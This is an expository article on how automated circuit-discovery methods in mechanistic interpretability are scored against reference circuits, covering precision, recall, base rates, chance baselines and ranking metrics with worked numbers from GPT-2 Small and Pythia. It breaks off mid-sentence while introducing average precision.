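# Scoring the recovery of small circuits in large neural networks: precision, recall and base rates

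## What a circuit-recovery score measures

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers assume that a network carries out any one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, mostly through a small share of those parts, which they call a circuit. They found the early circuits in language models largely by hand, and several groups have since published algorithms that automate the search. A circuit-recovery score grades such an algorithm by comparing the parts it selected with a reference circuit, which the graders treat as the correct answer. The score uses simple arithmetic from the evaluation of classifiers, but it is harder to interpret than to calculate, mainly because parts of the reference circuit are so rare, often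 a few hundred connections among tens of thousands.

### The transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks both read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. The input to any unit is therefore the sum of all earlier units' outputs, and each contribution can be examined separately. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this property to define the graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every node downstream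 of it.

Even a small language model can have tens or hundreds of thousands of edges. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Every head takes three separate inputs (its query, key and value, which determine where it attends and what it copies), so each earlier node has three edges to it. Across all layers, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, matching the figure from Hanna and colleagues. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,923 in the same model. The difference of 432 is exactly three per head, presumably because their graph also includes the links from a head's query, key and value to the head itself. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct,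 a newer but still small model.

A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example, a study of how GPT-2 Small handles indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It rated the right name as more likely than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others then steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads, however, make the correct answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads copy the name only when someone disables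 the regular ones.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit mainly in terms of heads. Conmy and colleagues needed a list of edges to score methods that select edges, so they converted the description by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next and adding the connections to MLP blocks. The resulting list has 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the graph.

### How the methods choose edges

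Nearly all the methods rely on ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with something uninformative and measuring how much the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. Wang and colleagues found zeros noisy, perhaps because later nodes rely on a component's average activity as a constant offset. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages keep information about the grammar but not about which name repeats. Conmy and colleagues mostly ran the model on such a "corrupted" sentence and inserted the resulting activity into the run on the original sentence. The choice of replacement can determine the result. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their method did poorly with corrupted activity but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

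That method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts from the complete graph and works backwards from the output, ablating each incoming edge of each node in turn. After each ablation, it measures how far the model's predictions are from the original ones using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If ablating an edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes that edge permanently. ACDC therefore returns a set of edges without individual scores, and the order in which it visits edges can affect the result.

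Testing edges one by one takes a pass through the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned edge attribution patching (EAP) into a discovery method that estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. An edge's score is the difference between its corrupted and clean activity, multiplied by the gradient of the task measure with respect to that activity. This score is a linear estimate of the effect of ablating the edge. EAP then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

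A linear estimate fails where the gradient is near zero at the clean input but a larger change would have an effect. EAP-IG, a variant with integrated gradients introduced by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points (they used five) on the line between the corrupted and the clean input.

Subnetwork Probing was developed to study which grammatical properties a language model encodes. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) trained a mask over the model's weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for every weight the mask left switched on. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to find circuits. Their mask interpolates each node between its clean and corrupted activity, and training keeps the predictions close to the full model's. After training, they round every mask value to 0 or 1 and count all edges between the surviving nodes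 as part of the circuit. Because the method selects nodes rather than individual edges, it is at a disadvantage when the score counts edges, so Conmy and colleagues also published scores by node.

All four remain in use or have close descendants. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that offers thirteen discovery algorithms, with EAP-IG as the recommended default.

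EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as though the rest of the network stayed intact. But as Wu and Barez note, the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects. This could matter for the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. While the regular Name Movers are working, ablating a backup head should change little, so a method that tests components one at a time is unlikely to select it, even though the reference circuit includes it.

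### Edges as a classification problem

Conmy and colleagues wanted to test whether a method identifies the subgraph that implements the model's algorithm and whether it leaves out components that take no part in it. They therefore treated discovery as binary classification. Every edge in the candidate pool (the edges the method could have selected) is either in the reference circuit or outside it, and the method either selects it or does not.

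In one run, Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. The reference circuit came from an earlier manual analysis and has 262 edges in their implementation. ACDC selected 68 edges, all of them in the reference.

| | In the reference circuit | Outside the reference circuit | Total |
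|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 68 (true positives) | 0 (false positives) | 68 |
| Not selected | 194 (false negatives) | 32,661 (true negatives) | 32,855 |
| Total | 262 | 32,661 | 32,923 |

Four ratios follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the reference circuit: 68 / 68, or 100%.
- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of the reference circuit that the method selected: 68 / 262, or 26%.
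- The false-positive rate is the share of edges outside the reference circuit that the method selected: 0 / 32,661, or 0%.
- The base rate is the share of the candidate pool that belongs to the reference circuit: 262 / 32,923, or 0.8%. It describes the task and does not depend on the method.

ACDC made no false selections in this run, but it missed about three quarters of the reference edges. Conmy and colleagues report the first fact in their abstract, along with the fact that ACDC rediscovered all five types of component in the circuit. Recall is 100% when counted by component type and 26% when counted by edge, so it depends heavily on granularity, the size of the unit counted.

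Recall measures how much of the right subgraph a method finds. To measure how well the method leaves out other edges, Conmy and colleagues used the false-positive rate. Precision would also work, but the two can give very different impressions. Suppose the run had selected 68 wrong edges as well as the 68 right ones. Precision would fall to 50%, but the false-positive rate would rise only to 0.2%, because its denominator is the very large number of edges outside the circuit.

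Plain accuracy, the share of all edges that a method labels correctly, is close to useless here. In the indirect-object task, 1,041 of 32,923 edges are true, so a method that selects nothing labels the other 31,882 correctly and is 96.8% accurate. In the Greater-Than task, selecting nothing is 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the actual ACDC run.

Besides inflating scores, accuracy can rank methods in the wrong order. Compared with selecting no edges, each true positive adds one correct label and each false positive removes one, so a selection is more accurate than an empty one only if more than half of its edges are correct. A method that recovered 1,000 of the 1,041 indirect-object edges along with 1,100 wrong ones would be useful to anyone trying to understand the behaviour, because it would narrow 32,923 candidates to 2,100 and miss only 41 of the circuit's edges. Yet its accuracy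 would be 96.5%, lower than that of an empty selection.

Some papers instead report the total number of false positives and false negatives, called the structural Hamming distance. This total rises as accuracy falls and has the same defect, unless the paper also reports the two kinds of error separately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) does so for 16 small transformers with known circuits. EAP-IG averaged 0.54 spurious and 1.65 missed edges per transformer, and the paper's own method, CircuitLasso, averaged 0.44 and 1.90. EAP-IG therefore made slightly fewer errors in total. The paper argues that spurious edges do more harm in practice, which would favour CircuitLasso, though that surely depends on the use. Someone who plans to study each selected edge by hand wants few spurious ones, whereas someone checking that a model has no further route to a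 behaviour should worry more about missed edges.

### Ranking, cut-offs and verification

Papers often use "circuit discovery" for three tasks that need different scores: ranking components by importance, choosing where to cut off the ranking, and checking whether a finished circuit does what researchers claim.

A ranking is good if true components tend to sit above false ones. One measure of this that needs no cut-off is AUROC, the chance that a random true component outranks a random false one. Syed and colleagues evaluated EAP this way, over every possible k. A ranking can do well even when the scores behind it are inaccurate. On a Python documentation-completion task, EAP's scores tracked the measured effects of ablation only weakly (R² = 0.27), yet EAP matched the reference circuits better than ACDC did when averaged over the paper's three tasks.

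Extracting a circuit also requires choosing a cut-off, and the same method can produce quite different circuits at different cut-offs. With the cut-off τ at 0.0575, ACDC's circuit for the indirect-object task contained nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. With τ at 0.00398 and a finer graph, ACDC selected 443 edges. The circuit now included the Negative Name Mover Heads and several heads that the manual analysis had not mentioned.

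Benchmarks tend to fix the circuit sizes in advance instead of leaving the threshold to the method. *MIB*, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, so that the threshold doesn't affect comparisons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, also point out that precision and recall can be calculated only when the true circuit is known, which it isn't for most behaviours. In the 2025 competition built on the benchmark, entrants could upload either nine finished circuits of set sizes or a single list of importance scores, which the organisers then cut at those sizes (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). This compares rankings fairly, but an entrant can do well without any idea of how large the true circuit is.

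Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in their entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, worked only on selection, which they say has had little attention. Most earlier work took the top-scoring edges or built the circuit greedily, adding the best available edge at each step. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy step with an exact optimiser that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments it clearly beat the greedy method on total score, but its circuits were hardly more faithful to the full model's behaviour. They suspect that the scores themselves are the problem, in which case no choice of cut-off would have fixed the ranking.

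Verification starts from a finished circuit, however it was produced, whereas Conmy and colleagues describe their own work as finding circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits. They checked whether each circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it takes away everything relevant to the task, and whether it is free of redundant edges. Two circuits compiled into transformers by design passed the strict form of all three tests. The indirect-object circuit passed none, although Shi and colleagues found that the circuits from trained models are still far from random subnetworks. Perfect precision and recall against the indirect-object circuit would therefore mean exactly matching a circuit that fails strict verification.

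Verification can also test a different circuit from the one the method selected. A common shortcut keeps all the outgoing edges of any node that has at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this with keeping only the edges in a core set that ACDC had selected. The circuit's accuracy at performing the task ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 with the shortcut and from 0.12 to 0.62 without it.

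## How the share of true components limits precision

In a graph of 32,923 edges, a false-positive rate of 1% means more than 300 wrong selections. The Greater-Than reference circuit has only 262 edges, so a method with that rate would return more wrong edges than right ones even if it found the entire circuit. Precision therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all components that are true, as well as on how well a method tells true components from false ones. The base rate depends on what researchers choose to count as a component.

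### The formula

Suppose the candidate pool has N components, and a share π of them belong to the reference circuit. The pool then holds πN true components and (1 − π)N false ones. A method with true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR selects TPR × πN of the true components and FPR × (1 − π)N of the false ones. Precision is the number of right selections divided by the number of all selections, and N cancels:

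precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

Dividing the right selections by the wrong ones gives the same relation in terms of odds, which is easier to reason with:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

If the share of true components is π, the odds that a random component is true are π to 1 − π. Selection by the method multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate (TPR/FPR), so a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% multiply them by 80. If half the components are true, the odds become 80 to 1 and precision is almost 99%. The Greater-Than task has about 125 false edges for every true one, so the odds become 80 to 125 and precision is 39%.

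Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, used this relation to predict how a classifier's precision changes with the proportion of positives. That proportion does not affect recall or the false-positive rate, because each is calculated within one class. Williams trained a classifier on a simple two-class problem and measured its performance on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The precision predicted from those measurements closely matched the classifier's actual precision on a test set with a tenth as many positives.

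The prediction worked because the positives in the smaller set came from the same distribution as those in the larger one. This isn't guaranteed in circuit discovery, because the extra edges of a larger network or a finer graph may be easier or harder to reject than the original ones. The formula shows what follows from given error rates, but it doesn't predict the rates themselves.

### Two circuits in GPT-2 Small

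Published edge counts for GPT-2 Small come from two slightly different graphs, and a base rate makes sense only if the circuit's edge count and the total come from the same one. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges for the indirect-object circuit and 262 for Greater-Than, in a graph of 32,923. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, count 963 and 235. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, so its two counts differ by three edges per head. The two published totals for the whole model, 32,923 and 32,491, also differ by three edges per head. Geng and colleagues therefore presumably leave out the links inside each head and use the smaller graph.

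The table gives the precision of an imaginary method with 80% recall.

| Reference circuit | Graph | Base rate | Precision at 10% false-positive rate | Precision at 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, 1,041 edges | 32,923 | 3.2% | 21% | 72% |
| Indirect object, 963 edges | 32,491 | 3.0% | 20% | 71% |
| Greater-Than, 262 edges | 32,923 | 0.80% | 6.0% | 39% |
| Greater-Than, 235 edges | 32,491 | 0.72% | 5.5% | 37% |

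Precision here depends heavily on the choice of circuit and barely on the choice between these two graphs. With identical error rates, the method's precision on the indirect-object task is almost twice that on Greater-Than at a 1% false-positive rate, and about three and a half times that at 10%. A paper that reported only precision could make the method look much better or worse by its choice of task.

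Turning the formula round gives the false-positive rate that a target precision requires:

FPR = TPR × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

To reach 90% precision at 80% recall, the method needs a false-positive rate of 0.29% on the 1,041-edge circuit, which allows 93 wrong edges. On the 262-edge circuit it needs a rate of 0.07%, which allows 23. At the same recall, 50% precision requires rates of 2.6% and 0.64%, respectively.

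### When the network grows and the circuit does not

At a given recall, precision depends only on the number of wrong edges. A method that finds 833 of the 1,041 indirect-object edges has 90% precision if it also includes 93 wrong ones, whether the network has thirty thousand edges or thirty million. Those 93 edges are a much smaller share of the pool in the larger network.

Suppose Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in which Wu and Barez count 386,713 edges, contained a circuit of 1,041 edges. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision would be 18%, so most of the edges identified would be wrong. The same rates give 72% precision in GPT-2 Small. Reaching 72% in the Llama model would require lowering the false-positive rate to 0.08%.

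Real circuits may well grow with the network, but some evidence suggests that they grow more slowly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied ACDC to five models of the Pythia family, on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The smallest model has 1,324 edges, and ACDC kept 30.9% of them on average, or about 410. The largest has 80,581 edges, and ACDC kept 2.8%, or about 2,260. The largest model's graph was therefore 61 times larger than the smallest's, but its circuit was only about 5.5 times larger.

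However, these circuits are ACDC's own output, and the study chose a separate threshold for each model. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, so the growth figure is rough. Parameter count is also a poor guide to the size of the pool. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-parameter model, and its graph has 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581 for the smaller model.

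### Scores at a fixed cut-off

Several scores combine precision and recall once a method has selected its components. The table shows these scores for the imaginary method with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and for the Greater-Than run in which ACDC selected 68 edges. All three columns use the 32,923-edge graph.

| | Indirect object, 80% recall and 1% false positives | Greater-Than, 80% recall and 1% false positives | Greater-Than, ACDC's 68 edges |
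|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong selections | 833 / 319 | 210 / 327 | 68 / 0 |
| Precision | 72% | 39% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Enrichment | 23 | 49 | 126 |
| Highest possible enrichment | 32 | 126 | 126 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Because the formula does not include true negatives, the huge number of correctly rejected edges cannot inflate F1 as it inflates accuracy. But F1 still falls as the base rate falls, because precision does.

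The ACDC run has perfect precision, but its recall is so low that its F1 is below that of the other Greater-Than selection, which includes 327 wrong edges. Someone who wants a short list of edges to study by hand would surely prefer the ACDC run. F-beta, the general version of F1, lets users express such a preference by treating recall as β times as important as precision. At β = 0.5, the ACDC run scores 0.64 and the other selection 0.44, so the order reverses.

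The Matthews correlation is the correlation between two yes-or-no labels, "selected" and "in the reference circuit":

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TN is the number of true negatives. The correlation is 0 on average for random selection and 1 for a perfect match. When true components are rare and the selection is small, TN is so large that the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, which is their geometric mean. F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers, so the Matthews correlation adds little to it in circuit discovery. The geometric mean penalizes a gap between precision and recall less, which is why the ACDC run with the large gap scores higher on the Matthews correlation than on F1.

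Precision at k is the precision of the k highest-ranked components. It is easy to explain and suits someone who has time to check k edges, but k has to fit the size of the circuit. At k = 1,000 on the Greater-Than task, even a perfect ranking would score 26%, because only 262 edges are true. Setting k to the size of the reference circuit avoids this problem and makes precision and recall equal. Geng and colleagues cut every method's output to the reference's size, though their aim was to compare how well circuits of equal size reproduce the model's behaviour.

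Enrichment is precision divided by the base rate, or how many times more common true components are in the selection than in the pool. For a given precision, enrichment is higher on tasks where true components are rarer and so harder to find. The imaginary method has lower precision on Greater-Than than on the indirect-object task but twice the enrichment. However, enrichment cannot exceed 1/π, so 49 out of a possible 126 on Greater-Than is hard to compare with 23 out of 32 on the indirect-object task. Enrichment alone is also a poor guide to whether a selection is usable, since three in every five edges selected on Greater-Than are wrong despite the 49-fold enrichment.

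Some scores do not depend on the base rate. Williams shows that one of them, precision gain, equals 1 − FPR/TPR, which is 0.99 for the imaginary method on both tasks. This makes such scores useful for comparing methods across tasks, but it also means that readers cannot work out from the score alone how many of the selected edges are wrong. Average precision, which summarises precision over many cut-offs for methods that rank components, still depends on the base rate.

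### What chance would give

If someone picks k components at random, without replacement, from a pool of N that contains P true ones, the number of correct picks follows the hypergeometric distribution. Its mean is kP/N, so the expected precision is the base rate, π = P/N, for any k. The standard deviation of the number of correct picks is √[k·π(1 − π)·(N − k)/(N − 1)].

ACDC found 68 Greater-Than edges, whereas 68 random edges would contain 0.54 on average. A random draw of 1,041 edges would contain about 33 indirect-object edges, give or take 6. Beating these numbers is weak evidence, because nearly any working method will do it. Most random sets of edges don't even connect the input to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, which did not have to be connected, and every circuit performed the task better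 than all 100. Significance tests and structured controls are harder to pass than these random comparisons.

Chance matters much more when researchers count heads. The indirect-object circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, so 26 heads drawn at random would include 4.7 of them on average. About one random draw in sixteen would include eight or more. A method that selected 26 heads, eight of them correct, would have 31% precision and recall, but this would be weak evidence that the method works. In one run, ACDC selected nine heads, all of them correct. This is much stronger evidence, because the probability of drawing nine correct heads at random is about 1 in 18 million.

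The same correction applies when a paper compares two circuits. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random circuits that each keep a share s of the graph's edges have an expected index of about s/(2 − s). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated ACDC runs on the same kind of input had an average index of 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.39 in the largest. Chance would give about 0.18 in the small model, where circuits keep almost a third of the edges, and 0.014 in the large one. Although the large model has the lower index, its overlap is about 27 times chance, compared with about 4 times in the small model.

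The small model's circuits share more of their edges, and their overlap could not have exceeded 5.5 times chance, so the large model's higher ratio to chance does not mean its circuits are more reproducible. The comparison shows that neither the raw index nor the ratio to chance can rank the two models fairly.

### Circuits with ten or twenty true components

Some reference circuits are tiny. The two compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues used have circuits of 10 and 15 edges, and Geng and colleagues use a circuit of eight heads for predicting acronyms. Recall on such circuits changes in large steps, since missing one of ten true components lowers it by ten percentage points.

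Treating each true component as an independent trial gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Wilson's method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives these 95% intervals:

| Recovered | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 210 of 262 | 80% | 75% to 85% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |

With only ten true components to find, a method that recovers half of such components in the long run could easily get the same score as one that recovers nine in ten. ACDC recovered every edge of the 10-edge circuit, but even that result is compatible with a long-run recall of about 72%.

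Recall on this one circuit is exactly 8 out of 10, so no interval applies. An interval is relevant when someone uses the result to predict how the method will do on other circuits of the same kind. Even the second-to-last interval is probably too narrow for that. Edges that share a head tend to be found or missed together, so 262 edges provide less information than 262 independent trials would. Testing more circuits would help more than testing more edges in one circuit.

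### Nodes, edges and separate inputs

Counting the indirect-object circuit in heads instead of edges raises its base rate from 3.2% to 18%. At 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, precision would rise from 21% to 64%, even though the network and the method's error rates stay the same. Scoring by heads is also an easier test, because it ignores how the heads connect.

The number of edges depends heavily on whether each head's query, key and value inputs are treated separately or pooled into one. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but their published graphs have 32,491 and 11,467 edges respectively. The Pythia figure results from giving each head one pooled input. Pooling the inputs in GPT-2 Small would leave 11,611 edges, which is 144 more than in Pythia because Pythia runs each layer's heads and MLP block side by side.

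The effect of pooling on the base rate depends on the circuit. Suppose an early head affects a later one only through its query. With separate inputs, that pair of heads contributes one true edge and two false ones, which pooling merges into one true edge. If the early head affects all three inputs, pooling turns three true edges into one. Pooling would therefore turn the 963 indirect-object edges into 321 to 963 edges, for a base rate between 2.8% and 8.3%. Conmy and colleagues' reference assigns many of the links between heads to the query alone or to the key and value together, so the actual base rate is probably above 2.8%. Pooling also counts an edge as correct when a method finds the right pair of heads but the wrong input.

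### Token positions

Most automatic methods treat an edge as one component at every position in the text, while researchers who work by hand usually distinguish between positions. In the small model that completes Python documentation, for instance, the manual analysis found that one head had different functions at two positions. ACDC could not separate these functions because Conmy and colleagues ran it on a graph without positions.

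Splitting edges by position makes the pool much larger. The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so GPT-2 Small would have 454,874 edges within positions (14 × 32,491), plus the attention links between positions. If each of the 963 reference edges mattered at only one position, the base rate would fall from 3.0% to 0.2%. At 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision would then be about 15%.

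Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that ignoring position lowers both precision and recall. Recall falls because an edge with a strong positive effect at one position and an equally strong negative effect at another gets a total score of zero, so the method drops it. Precision falls when an edge with small effects at many positions outranks an edge with one large effect. A method that ignores position also has to include a selected edge at every position, even if it matters at only one.

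Haklay and colleagues measured both distortions on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small by comparing rankings of edges. To test for cancellation, they summed EAP scores across positions with and without their signs. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made the same way from different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%. To test whether many small effects outweighed a large one, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position. Those lists differed in 17.5% of their entries, against 3.6% for the control. The way scores are combined across positions therefore changes which edges look important, although these comparisons do not show which of the differing edges were true.

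Their own method extends EAP to score each edge at each position, including the attention links between positions. Real sentences vary in length, so the method uses a schema, a list of labelled spans that every example shares. For instance, "War" and "Black Plague" can fill the same span in two sentences, even though "Black Plague" is longer. A language model wrote and applied the schemas. When it was also told which tokens most affected the studied model, its schemas worked about as well as those written by people.

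On Greater-Than, the position-specific circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Results were similar on the indirect-object task, and on a gender-bias task in the larger Llama-3-8B. Some of the reduction in edges probably comes from how they are counted. Greater-Than prompts in this study have 12 tokens, so an ordinary edge presumably counts 12 times, even if 11 of the copies do nothing. That could explain a twelvefold difference but not one of several orders of magnitude. Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness, not agreement with a reference circuit, so their results support the claim about precision only indirectly.

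A larger pool of candidates does not necessarily lower precision. The formula gives a lower figure only if the error rates stay the same, and a method that distinguishes positions may easily reject the extra edges. The schema also sets the size of the pool, since a schema with nine spans produces fewer candidates than one with 14, so two papers could study the same task in the same model and still have different base rates.

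### Edges that cannot matter

Some graphs contain edges that no sensible method would select. GPT-2 Small, with pooled inputs, has 24,806 ordered pairs of nodes, but only 11,611 are possible connections. The rest run backwards or link heads in the same layer. Counting these impossible edges as candidates would roughly halve the false-positive rate and double the enrichment of any method that never selects them.

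Precision, recall and F1 would stay the same, because they depend only on which edges the method selected and which are true. In the formula, the lower base rate and the lower false-positive rate cancel. This is a good reason to publish the raw numbers of correct and incorrect selections, which do not depend on how broadly the pool is defined.

The links inside each head are easier to get right than most edges. If the 78 extra edges in Conmy and colleagues' indirect-object reference are such links, 18% of these links are true, compared with 3% of all other edges. A link probably counts as true whenever its head belongs to the circuit, so a method that finds the head gets credit for it a second time.

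An edge can also be possible in general but inactive on the inputs researchers use. The copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses sequences of 21 tokens, and the clean and corrupted versions differ only in the last five. Information in these models flows only forwards, so activity at the first 16 positions is the same in both versions, and swapping that activity between versions changes nothing. The study pooled positions, but if the graph were split by position, about three quarters of the edges within positions would have exactly zero effect. Every method would reject these edges, which would make its false-positive rate look excellent.

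Recall could also fall. The model may well use some edges at those early positions, for example to record which token came before the one it later has to copy. No method that compares these two versions could detect them, so a reference circuit that includes them would limit recall however good the method is.

### Methods that select nodes

Counting every edge between the nodes a method keeps, as Conmy and colleagues do for Subnetwork Probing, produces false positives even when the nodes are right. For example, a circuit that is a chain of ten nodes in ten different layers has nine edges, but 45 edges are possible among those nodes. A method that selected exactly the right nodes would have 100% edge recall and 20% edge precision.

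The reference for the Python documentation circuit, for example, has 37 of the model's 1,377 edges. Conmy and colleagues also counted a version that specifies only eight heads and keeps all their connections, which has 464 edges. If a node method chose exactly those heads and its edges were counted the same way, its precision would be at most 8% and its false-positive rate at least 32%, though its recall could still be perfect. The low precision would accurately describe the edges, but it would be unfair to conclude from it that the method had selected the wrong part of the network.

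Geng and colleagues used InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, whose own evaluation code keeps whole nodes. To run these circuits edge by edge, they had to keep every outgoing edge of every node in the circuit, because copying only the listed edges could leave out signals that the original evaluation preserved. One circuit grew from 30 edges to 587, and the ten they used grew by factors of 6 to 20. So even where researchers know the correct circuit, its size and base rate depend on whether they run it as nodes or as edges.

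Mueller and colleagues needed a way to compare the sizes of such different circuits for the *MIB* benchmark. They count a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a method keeps only some of a node's neurons (here, the individual dimensions of its output), each outgoing edge counts in proportion:

weighted edge count = the sum, over all edges in the circuit, of (neurons kept in the sending node / all neurons in the sending node)

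Dividing the weighted edge count by the number of possible edges gives a percentage. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: three to each of the 132 heads in later layers, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. Keeping all 768 dimensions of that head's output adds 409 to a circuit's weighted count, and keeping 192 of them adds about 102. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges, so keeping it adds at most 2.

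This explains much of the poor showing of node-level circuits in *MIB*. The benchmark's four smallest circuit sizes allow at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of the edges. A single first-layer head accounts for 1.3% of the edges in GPT-2 Small's graph, so it does not fit into any of them. On the indirect-object task in that model, attribution patching came within 0.03 of the full model's behaviour when it scored edges and within 0.36 when it scored nodes, averaged over circuit sizes. Random circuits came within 0.75. *MIB* also attributes the weak node-level results to the number of edges each node adds. The weighted count makes sizes comparable, but it also assumes that a circuit should have few edges. Someone who only wants to know which heads matter has no reason to penalise a head for having many edges.

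The worst confusion arises when a paper reports the size of one circuit and the performance of another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) measured the effect of this mismatch on accuracy, using the edges that ACDC selected under all five of its input conditions. Keeping all of a node's outgoing edges, instead of only the selected ones, raised the circuit's accuracy on the copying task by 0.22 in the smallest Pythia model and by 0.85 in the largest. This shortcut restores more edges in a larger network. ACDC may have selected only one of a first-layer head's outgoing edges, of which the study counts 46 in the smallest model and 392 in the largest.

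Keeping all outgoing edges is legitimate if the claim is about nodes, and for InterpBench it was the only way to reproduce the original circuits. But the circuit that then performs the task includes all the restored edges, so they should count toward its size and precision.

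## ROC area, average precision and other scores for ranked components

Precision and recall evaluate one selection of edges. Methods such as EAP and EAP-IG score every edge and so produce a full ranking, whose evaluation shouldn't depend on the choice of cutoff. The two usual metrics for a ranking are AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve. When true edges are rare, the same ranking can look much better on one metric than on the other.

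### Two curves from one list

Suppose a method ranks 100 edges, and the five true ones are at ranks 1, 3, 6, 15 and 40. Moving the cut-off down the list one edge at a time gives a recall, false-positive rate and precision at each rank. The table shows these values at the ranks where true edges appear.

| Cut-off after rank | True edges selected | False edges selected | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
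|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 3.2% | 50% |
| 15 | 4 | 11 | 80% | 11.6% | 27% |
| 40 | 5 | 35 | 100% | 36.8% | 12.5% |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. It starts at the bottom left, with nothing selected, and ends at the top right, with everything selected. Each true edge on the way down the list moves the curve up by 1/5, and each false edge moves it right by 1/95. A false edge therefore adds a strip to the area that is 1/95 wide and as high as the recall at that point. One false edge comes when recall is 20%, two when it is 40%, eight at 60%, 24 at 80% and the remaining 60 at 100%:

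AUROC = (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.6 + 24 × 0.8 + 60 × 1) / 95 = 0.895

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 5 × 95 = 475 pairs of a true edge and a false one, and the true edge ranks higher in 425 of them, or 89.5%. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random true edge outranks a random false one, with ties counting as half.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same cut-offs. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the true edges:

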